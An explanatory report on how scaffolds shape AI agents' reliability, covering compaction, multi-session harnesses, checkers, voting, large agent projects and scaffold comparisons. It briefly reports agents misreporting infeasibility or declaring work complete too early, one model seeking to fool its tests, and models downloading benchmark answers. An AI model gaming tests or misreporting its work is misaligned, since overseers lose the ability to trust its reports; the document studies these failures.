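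Summaries can also contain claims that the record doesn't support. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific entry in a summary. The agent can't tell which entries came from real results and which were guesses. The paper proposes having another model compare each entry with the original record and delete unsupported ones before the agent sees the summary.

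### How an agent forgets a decision

An agent can also keep the important facts but lose its place in the task. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which a user was getting unwanted line breaks when copying text from a terminal. The agent, running the small open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, found a way to do what the user had asked and decided to use it, but the scaffold compacted the record before the agent had built anything. Afterwards, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that its original approach was impossible.

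The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the scaffold left out when it asked the model for a summary. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each of three compaction methods. They also ran it 15 times without compaction, and the agent kept to its plan every time.

The researchers' own method kept the agent on its plan about twice as often as either alternative. It keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible text, shortens each tool call, and removes results and reasoning, without asking a model for a summary. It then tells the agent what is missing, and a subagent can search the full record, including the old reasoning. The evidence comes from one session, found because compaction had already gone wrong in it, and the researchers were testing their own design. But they got a similar result with a second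 model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

### One job over many sessions

Scaffolds can also save information in files before the context window fills up. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) described a scaffold for building a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website. Each session starts with an empty context window, so the agent has to learn the project's state from files.

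In the first session, the agent turns the request into a list of more than 200 features. Each entry includes steps for testing the feature and starts marked as failing. The agent also writes a script to start the website, creates a progress file, and saves a first version of the project in Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files.

Each later session adds one feature. Suppose the next feature is a button that opens a new chat. The agent reads the progress file, starts the website and quickly tests that it still works. It then writes the code for the button and follows the test steps in a browser, clicking the button and checking that an empty conversation appears both on the page and in the sidebar. If everything works, the agent saves the new version, marks the feature as passing and leaves a note for the next session. If each session took ten minutes, 200 features would take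 about 33 hours.

The design addresses two failures that Anthropic had seen. Agents often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished. In other runs, an agent in a later session saw that much of the work was done and declared the whole job complete. Working on one feature at a time limits the first problem, and keeping a list of failing features makes the second less likely. Starting each session with a fresh context should also reduce self-conditioning, because the model's earlier mistakes are no longer in the conversation.

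But the agent judges its own work. If it wrongly passed one feature in 100, the finished website would have two broken features on average, and later sessions would have little reason to check them. The agent can also damage its notes. Anthropic's team stored the list as structured data because its models were less likely to overwrite that than ordinary text. And if the first session writes a bad design decision into the list, every later session may have to follow that decision.

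### How Anthropic changed the design

In 2026, Anthropic divided the work of building software among three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a builder wrote the program, and an evaluator used it as a customer would. The planner avoided technical details because a mistake there could affect everything built afterwards. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. They agreed on 27 criteria for one stage of a program for making video games.

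Anthropic added the evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was mediocre. When a single agent built the game maker, the result looked plausible, but the characters didn't respond to the keyboard. The three-agent version was playable but cost more than 20 times as much. One demonstration can't show how often the extra agents help, but it does show the kind of fault an evaluator can find by using the program.

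The evaluator made mistakes too. Early versions found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Anthropic had to rewrite the evaluator's instructions several times. When the agents later built a music program, the evaluator could operate the controls but couldn't hear the music.

Anthropic also removed parts of the scaffold that newer models no longer needed. The original version started fresh sessions partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish hastily when it estimated that it was near its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't, so the new scaffold used one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into stages and had the evaluator test the program only after the builder had finished. The builder then worked for more than two hours without instructions on which feature to build next.

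### Restarting after a crash

The software or machine that an agent runs on may fail during a run that lasts for hours. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that writes every event in a run to a permanent log, stored separately from the scaffold and the environment where the agent runs its code. If that environment fails, the model gets an error message and can request a new one. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event. The agent can also use the log to look up details that compaction has removed from its context.

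A log restores the record of a run, but it doesn't undo the agent's actions. If the scaffold crashes after a payment goes through but before it records the result, the restarted agent may pay again. The log also preserves any wrong assumptions the agent made before the crash.

### Subagents

A main agent can avoid filling its own context window by giving part of the job to a subagent. For example, it might ask a subagent to find where a program handles logins. The subagent reads forty files in its own context window and returns one paragraph, so the main agent's context grows by only that paragraph.

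That paragraph can leave out something important, just as a compaction summary can. The subagent may also break a rule because the main agent didn't pass it on.

Careful notes can help the main agent keep track of what its subagents report. In Slack's scaffold for investigations, a "director" agent decides what to ask several expert agents and keeps a journal. The journal has separate entries for decisions, confirmed findings, and patterns the director has noticed. A guess is then less likely to be mistaken for a fact later, if the director puts each note in the right category.

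### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

METR's two main scaffolds and the two commercial coding agents it compared them with combine these parts in different ways:

| Scaffold | How it chooses each action | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One model reasons, acts and sees the result | None |
| Triframe | An advisor suggests a strategy, several model instances propose actions, and several others rate them | The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action |
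| Codex | One model in a simple loop | Detailed instructions, a to-do list and a better file editor |
| Claude Code | One model in a simple loop | Detailed instructions, a to-do list and subagents that search code or plan |

Triframe can reject a bad action before it does harm, which is useful when one unlucky choice could ruin a run. But it needs many more calls to the model for each step. A false statement in the shared record may also mislead the advisor, the proposers and the raters.

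More elaborate scaffolds aren't always better. METR found no clear difference in time horizon between its own scaffolds and the commercial ones. However, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that changing the scaffold could move a single model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points.

### Models that call themselves

Compaction works poorly when almost every detail of a long input matters. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed keeping the input out of the model's context window. The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only its length, its beginning and instructions for reading parts of it. The model then writes programs that examine the input and call a language model on pieces of it.

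Suppose the input is 10,000 customer reviews and the question is how many complain about delivery. The main model could write a loop that sends 100 reviews at a time to a fresh model call, stores the 100 labels it returns, and adds up the complaints. The main model then doesn't have to read all the reviews or do the counting itself.

With ordinary subagents, the main model has to write out each request, which limits how many it can make. Here, a few lines of code can make thousands of calls. The answer can also be longer than the context window, because the program can assemble it in a variable.

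Zhang and colleagues compared this method with others using GPT-5. The table shows scores out of 100 on three kinds of question:

| Method | Finding facts in 1,000 documents | Using nearly every line | Comparing pairs of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the input in a file | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
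| Recursive model, up to three levels | 92 | 58 | 76 |

Putting the input in a file was enough for finding facts. Recursive calls helped most with comparing pairs, a task GPT-5 alone failed even though the input easily fitted in its context window. The test was somewhat unfair to compaction, because a much smaller model wrote its summaries to save money.

The method depends on the model dividing the problem sensibly and writing working code. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, often made programming errors, and its score on questions that used nearly every line fell from 48 to 26 when it could make a second level of calls. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, the method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26% to 5.6%. With hints on how to divide the problems, its mathematics score rose to 32%. A few runs also cost far more than usual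 because the model kept struggling to find an answer.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a model that learns to do some of its own context management. The model opens a new context for a subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer to the earlier context.

### Training a model inside its scaffold

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model using their scaffold. Although the examples came from unrelated tasks, Qwen3-8B's scores with the scaffold rose by a median of 28% across four tasks. The scaffold had not changed, so the improvement came from the model learning to use it.

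Developers can also train models to handle compaction. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does this for its Composer model. Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. During training, the model summarises its own work and continues from the summary, so it can practise on tasks much longer than its context window. The model is more likely to earn a reward when its summary helps it finish the task.

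A model trained to write and use its own summaries may do worse in a scaffold that handles them differently, which makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Scaffolds such as Codex and Claude Code are also tuned to their makers' models. METR thinks that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might work much better in Codex than GPT-5 does.

Training may not stop summaries from leaving out rules. Salle and colleagues suspect that models write summaries geared to continuing the task, and an agent can often continue without a record of what it is forbidden to do. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, training does little to teach a model to keep those rules in its summaries.

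## Can splitting, checking and voting drive errors towards zero?

Errors can fall very close to zero when a program can recognise a right answer, or when a job splits into small steps and the model rarely makes the same mistake twice. In 2025, a small model made more than a million moves in a puzzle without an error. A year later, Claude and a mathematician produced a 17-million-line proof that passed every check. Without a dependable checker, the same methods leave some errors that more attempts can't remove.

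### Trying again until something passes

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each try, the tries are independent, and a perfect checker recognises success. The chance of success within n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time gets to 83% with five tries and 97% with ten.

Real checkers sometimes reject good work and accept bad work. Let a be the chance that the checker accepts good work, and f the chance that it accepts bad work. On each try, the agent does good work and gets it accepted with probability pa, and does bad work and gets it accepted with probability (1 − p)f. If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the chance that the accepted work is good is:

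pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.3, a = 0.95 and f = 0.1, this is 0.285/0.355, or about 80%. The formula does not include the number of tries, so more retries cannot raise this figure.

| Tries allowed | Success with a perfect checker | Imperfect checker accepts good work | Imperfect checker accepts bad work | Imperfect checker accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
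| 5 | 83.2% | 71.3% | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 80.3% | 19.7% | 0% |

Retrying also raises the chance of ending up with bad work from 7% to almost 20%. If bad work does more harm than no work, it may be better to stop after a few rejections and ask a person.

The checker multiplies the odds that the work is good by a/f, which is 9.5 here. For 99% of accepted work to be good, it could accept only about one in 240 bad attempts. The same checker is much less useful on harder tasks. If the agent succeeds on only 1% of tries, 91% of the accepted work is bad.

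A second checker with the same error rates would raise the 80% to 97% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both accept the same bad work, the second adds nothing. The formula also treats f as fixed, but an agent that looks for ways to fool its tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR tested it, can raise f as it retries.

### Voting on a million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting instead of a checker. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution did well up to five or six disks and then failed almost completely.

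Meyerson and colleagues used a new model call for each move. The prompt contained a procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the new position, which went into the next prompt. Each prompt left out all moves before the previous one, so a long history could not cause errors.

For each move, the system collected replies until one answer had k more votes than any other. To see how often the right answer wins, assume the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, then swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer wins the new sequence. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, so it gives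 the overall odds that the right answer wins. Its chance of winning is therefore:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of getting every step right is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. With 99% accuracy per reply and a million steps:

| Lead needed (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
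| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four takes 4.1 votes per step on average, because the first four replies nearly always agree. A job a thousand times longer would need a lead of six. The total number of votes therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

The saving depends on voting after every step. If each call made 1,000 moves with the same accuracy per move, almost no reply would be entirely correct, so the system would need a huge number of replies before enough agreed. By the researchers' formula, the whole job would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

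The full run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, and required a lead of three votes. The system discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the model had often become confused when it wrote them. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

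That took more than three million model calls. Even the shortest replies in the first round of voting were about 256 tokens long, so the model must have written at least 800 million tokens, and probably many more. The researchers estimate that choosing this model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

### What the million-step result depends on

The prompt gave the model the plan, including exactly how to choose each move, and a short conventional program can print the same moves almost at once. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test how well models carry out a plan, separately from whether they can devise one. They also knew the right answer to every step, which isn't available in most real projects, so they could measure the model's accuracy before choosing k.

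The errors were also nearly independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times. But a sample of that size could easily miss a problem that affects one step in 10,000, and the full puzzle would have about 100 such steps. In the full run, when the system kept long or badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding those replies removed some of these shared errors.

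One step needed 18 votes. The researchers published two of the wrong replies. In both, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and put disk 13 on the much smaller disk 2. It wrote down the resulting position differently each time, so the system counted the replies as different answers, which split the votes for the wrong move.

Voting increases errors when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the right answer wins only 16% of the time when a lead of four votes is required, and less than 2% of the time when a lead of ten is required. One such step in a million-step run would probably ruin the run.

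In a small follow-up experiment, the team had agents choose how to split a multiplication problem and then solve the pieces, voting on both. The system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of those with six digits. But arithmetic is very regular, and it is always clear whether two answers match. Two business plans or two programs will almost never be identical, so someone or something has to judge whether they are equivalent before counting votes.

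Agents have since succeeded at work far more varied than the moves in a puzzle, using a proof checker instead of votes. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build a platform that arranges a large proof as a tree of smaller statements. Many agents can work on different statements at once in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic used the platform to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. It could follow a proof that mathematicians had already published.

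### Three large projects

Three projects from 2026 show how the quality of the checker affects what large amounts of agent work produce.

| | C compiler | Web browser | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | 17 million lines |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak | Not disclosed |
| Time | Two weeks | About a week for the longest run | Months |
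| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Main checker | Test suites and an existing compiler | Rust compiler, web standards and screenshots | Lean proof checkers |

The browser probably cost much more than the compiler. Cursor, the company behind it, says its agents used trillions of tokens. At the compiler project's average price per token, each trillion would cost about $9 million, although Cursor used different models and may have paid much less.

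### The compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. There was no lead agent, so each agent claimed a task by saving a small file, did the work, merged its code with the other agents' and picked another task. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose again.

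This went well while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. But when they tried to compile Linux, which is effectively one giant test, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, a long-established C compiler. A new test compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If Linux worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it didn't, an agent could switch more files to GCC until it found the one that caused the failure. This let different agents find different bugs.

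Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received. He warns that the checker has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks on every change.

The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most standard test suites. It still can't replace an ordinary compiler. The code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. It also needs GCC to compile the code for one stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but the fixes often broke something else.

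In a review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, compared the compiler to a competent textbook implementation by a strong undergraduate team. Much of the remaining weakness was in speed and design, possibly because tests of whether code works don't reject code for being clumsy.

### The browser

Cursor's browser project had a much looser checker. Lin announced the project in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026. At first the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. They failed to release tasks, avoided difficult ones and spent most of their time waiting, so 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. In the final design, planning agents divided up the work and gave each piece to a worker that had no information about the rest of the project.

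The workers could consult the official web standards, and the Rust compiler rejected many kinds of faulty code. Agents also compared screenshots of web pages with reference images. But *Towards self-driving codebases* explains that the team deliberately let agents save code that did not compile. The system was making around 1,000 changes an hour, and when every change had to be correct, a single typo could halt all work while many agents tried to fix it. With the looser rule, agents soon repaired most errors, and the number of errors stayed small and steady.

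Even if the number of errors stayed small and steady, averaging five independent errors at any moment, the code would be free of errors less than 1% of the time. This could help explain why a programmer, embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, got 34 errors when compiling the browser and found no version that compiled cleanly among the last 100 changes. Lin says a system like this needs a separate copy of the code, which an agent regularly cleans up for release.

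Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that a week later Lin demonstrated a working version. It loaded Wikipedia and CNN slowly but well enough to use. JavaScript, which many websites need, did not work because an agent had turned it off while other agents were still building support for it.

Nobody could steer the agents during a run, so people mainly contributed the scaffold and the instructions, which they revised between runs. Gaps in those instructions caused some of the faults. Lin had asked for a browser built from scratch but hadn't said which existing code the agents couldn't use, and they used an existing page-layout library. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries, which corrected the problem.

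*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the critic then built a simpler browser in three days with one agent. It had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's, and could display ordinary pages. Lin had a different aim, which was mainly to study how agents work together, but the comparison is still a good reason not to judge such projects by how much code they produce.

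### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, written in Lean with Claude. If each of its 17 million lines independently had a 99.99% chance of being correct, we would expect about 1,700 errors. But Lean rejects invalid steps however confident the model is, so Claude could keep trying until each step passed.

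The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after confirming four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had examined it.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
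- The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, as did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

Using several checkers makes it much less likely that a bug in one of them let a false proof through. Separate tests in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contained no hidden extra assumptions.

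Only people can confirm that a formal statement means what they intend. Checking this was easier here because the statement is famous and mathematicians had written it in Lean before the proof existed. A company that wanted to prove its payroll software correct would first have to write an exact description of correct payroll, and no later check would catch a mistake in that description.

Alpöge also contributed a good deal of the mathematics. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes choosing two ideas to combine and guiding Claude to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that the work involved months of repeated expert guidance.

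Even with a perfect checker, an agent still has to come up with a good idea. If each attempt has practically no chance of success, even many retries won't help. In August, Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude couldn't settle the hypothesis and produced a lesser result instead.

When the proof was released, its main defect was that nobody could read it. Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Lean checks a proof's validity but not its clarity. Alpöge also didn't disclose how much computing power the work took (Grey Enlightenment, *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, 2026), so we don't know how much is needed for this level of reliability.

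### Models as judges

Most open-ended work has no equivalent of Lean, so developers often have another model judge it. On the freelance projects described earlier, the automatic judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%. This means that people agreed with at most 35% of the judge's passes, and that the judge passed at least 12% of the projects people rejected.

That rate is close to the 10% in the worked example, but the result is much worse because the agent rarely does acceptable work. If the agent retried each project until this judge accepted it, roughly two-thirds of what it delivered would be unacceptable. The judge could still help find obvious faults, since its rejections are much more informative than its acceptances.

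Cursor also tried a judge in one version of the browser scaffold, a separate agent that decided at the end of each cycle whether the work was complete. Lin's team later removed it, partly because the other agents seemed good at following instructions to the end. The lead agent then had to plan, supervise, review code and decide when to stop, and it began to declare success too early. Lin attributes this to the lead agent having too many roles, so the episode doesn't show how accurate the judge was.

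A judge is likely to do better when checking is easier than doing the work. For example, it can run a program or click a button, as Anthropic's evaluator did. It has less of an advantage on design work, where finding faults takes much of the same skill as avoiding them.

### Shared blind spots

A judge may also misunderstand a request in the same way as the agent it is judging, especially if both run on the same model. Suppose a fifth of an agent's bad work comes from misreadings the judge shares, and the judge accepts all of that work but still only 10% of the other bad work. It then accepts 28% of all bad work, up from 10%. In the earlier example, the share of accepted work that is good falls from 80% to 59%.

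Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps. Requiring two to approve raises the share to 65%, compared with 97% for two checkers whose mistakes are fully independent. A third doesn't raise it further, because it accepts the same misreadings and rejects a little more good work.

Voting has the same weakness. Agent B from the first section, which has an 80% chance of succeeding at any task, would reach at least 98% if it voted until one answer led by three votes and its answers were easy to compare. Agent A, which always fails the same two tasks out of ten, would stay at 80% with any number of votes. Real agents are often more like A, since METR's repeated runs of the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

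Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, so that one odd reading doesn't dominate. This helps only if the wording or the model caused the error. If the request itself is ambiguous, or every model has learned the same error, the votes will still agree on the wrong answer. Checkers that work in a completely different way are safer. Comparing the new compiler with GCC was so effective because GCC was unlikely to contain the same bugs.

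An agent's owner can estimate how much voting will help before paying for it. Zhao describes a test by Tran-Truong and Le that compares pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, with the single-run success rate raised to the power k. If the two are about equal, failures are mostly random and voting should remove many of them. In the 2024 shop tests, GPT-4o's pass^8 was far above its single-run rate raised to the eighth power, so a vote would often have confirmed a wrong answer.

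## How much comes from the scaffold, and how much from the model?

For today's leading models, swapping one good general-purpose scaffold for another usually changes the success rate by a few percentage points, while swapping the model usually changes it much more. The scaffold has a larger effect when it suits the model badly, when it is tuned to a particular kind of task, or when it splits the work among several agents, which can make results much better or much worse.

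### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR usually measures time horizons with its own scaffolds, so its figures might be too low if commercial coding agents are better. In February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and the simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in both Codex and the more elaborate Triframe.

To see how much the results depended on the particular tasks in the suite, METR repeatedly drew random samples of the results and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards METR's own scaffold, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

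Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at the limit of 8 million tokens per run, so METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

The test could have missed a moderate difference, because time horizon estimates are so uncertain. METR also describes its adaptations of the two products as rough, and thinks discouraging the agents from giving up early might help. It doubts that using GPT-5-Codex instead of GPT-5 would more than double the horizon. But even a doubling would equal about four months of progress at the 2026 pace.

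Critics argued in April 2026 that METR's chart understated what agents could do. They thought much of the improvement programmers noticed during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, not from the models. They had assumed that METR never tested these products, but corrected this when readers pointed out the February results. A METR employee replied that it had also tested other scaffolds from the research literature.

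The critics may still be partly right about everyday use. People usually work alongside Claude Code and Codex, answering their questions and correcting their mistakes, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR's test can't measure how much a scaffold helps a person steer an agent.

### Changing the scaffold or just running it again

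An agent's score varies between runs of the same setup, so a small difference between two scaffolds may be chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured both the variation between runs and the differences between scaffolds. They tested seven models on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line and never compacts the record. Liu and Han turned off internet access because, in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix in 71% of their attempts.

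On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same agent changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks across many pairs of runs. Changing the scaffold also changed the result on 13%, while changing the model changed it on 26%. Agents edited much the same files after a change of scaffold as they did after a rerun.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code. It passed 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code, but using them together gave no advantage on these tasks. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code was about two points ahead, which could be due to chance.

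A single run can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three scaffolds in its first run on the larger set, but in its second run it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode. The second run alone would have suggested a statistically significant scaffold effect, but the difference was not significant when Liu and Han combined the two runs.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a way to divide the variation in scores between the model and the scaffold:

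score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + variation between reruns

The model effect is how far a model's average across all scaffolds is from the overall average, and the scaffold effect is how far a scaffold's average across all models is from it. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular pairing does than those two effects predict. Each part's share of the variation is the sum of its squares over all the results, divided by the total for all three parts.

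By this method, the model accounts for about 96% of the variation in Liu and Han's average scores on the 45 hardest tasks, and the scaffold accounts for less than 1%. The remaining 4% or so is a mixture of interaction between the two and chance. Opus 5.5 scores far higher than the other six models, but even without it the model's share is about 86%.

These shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers choose. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compared deliberately different scaffolds on long coding tasks. The scaffold caused more variation than the model, and changing it reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons. But the models scored within 2.5 to 5 points of each other, so a small change in scores could reverse their order.

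### When a scaffold suits one model and not another

Liu and Han did find some large differences, but only for particular pairings of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set of tasks. The likely cause is a limit on the length of each reply. When a reply is cut off, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. OpenCode had 34 runs that ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of them failed.

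With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but the two scaffolds were less than two points apart on the larger set.

Cost varied more between scaffolds than success rates did. Running GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code cost three to four times as much as in OpenCode, with no detectable improvement in results. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a scaffold that sends fewer tokens per step isn't always cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code because it took 141 steps per task instead of 104.

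*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested more scaffolds on more varied work, running ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, such as cleaning sales data and collecting documents from job applicants. For nine of the models, the average score (with partial credit) was 5 to 9.5 points higher in the best scaffold than in the worst. For Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was 39 points. OpenCode was that model's best scaffold here, although it had been the worst in Liu and Han's software tests. So the best scaffold for a model on one kind of work may not be the best on another.

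The scaffold mattered more for completing tasks in full. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of the ten models, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by nine percentage points between scaffolds. Each agent attempted each task only once, so part of that difference is due to chance. If repeating a run changed the result on 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's test, the best and worst of seven identical scaffolds would differ by about four points by chance alone.

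One pair of runs shows how an agent can complete part of a task and still fail it. An applicant had sent a revised CV and a declaration that was still valid. In one scaffold, GPT-5.6 Luna saved both documents. In another, it saved only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the applicant an unnecessary reminder. It later checked its saved files but missed the error because it didn't compare them with what the applicant had sent.

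Starace found the 28-point difference on GAIA by running Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two sets of questions with three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of a planner, an actor and a rater. A software fault stopped many of the runs in the two more elaborate scaffolds. The 28-point figure excludes those runs, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points.

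Part of the difference may come from the tools, since the ReAct agents had to operate a web browser while the other agents had a search tool. Starace also ran every model without its reasoning mode. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan first may make up for some of that missing reasoning, so it could help less in ordinary use.

### A notepad that didn't help

Adding a useful-sounding feature can make an agent worse, as Khanal and colleagues found when they gave an agent a notepad for memory. The agent could save notes to it, and the scaffold included the whole notepad in the instructions at every step.

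On tasks that take a person more than half an hour, Kimi K2.5's average partial credit fell from 0.85 to 0.71 with the notepad, and Mistral Small 3.2's fell from 0.71 to 0.58. Of the other eight models, two lost 0.06 and 0.08, and six lost 0.03 or less.

Khanal and colleagues blame the notepad's overhead. Writing a note uses up a step, and the growing notepad takes up space at every later step. This overhead was especially harmful because they limited each run to 120,000 input tokens. If the notepad averaged 300 tokens, including it in 50 steps would use 15,000 tokens, an eighth of the limit.

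The limit also kept the runs fairly short, so the agent's full history was probably still in its context window and the notes repeated what it could already read. Anthropic's progress files, by contrast, carry information into a new session. The result is good evidence against adding a notepad to every agent, but it doesn't show that notes are useless once the agent can no longer read its original history.

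### Scaffolds designed by an agent

The largest gains come from tuning a scaffold to a particular test. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), an agent did the tuning. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, read the code, scores and full records of earlier scaffolds, worked out why they had failed and wrote new ones. A typical search tried about 60 scaffolds. On a text-classification task, the search worked much better when the agent could read the full records than when it had only scores and summaries.

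Lee and colleagues compared their results with published scores on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult tasks that agents carry out from a command line:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 27.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 28.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 33.7% |
| Found by Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 37.6% |

A scaffold called ForgeCode has the highest published score with Opus 4.6, at 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score from the public code.

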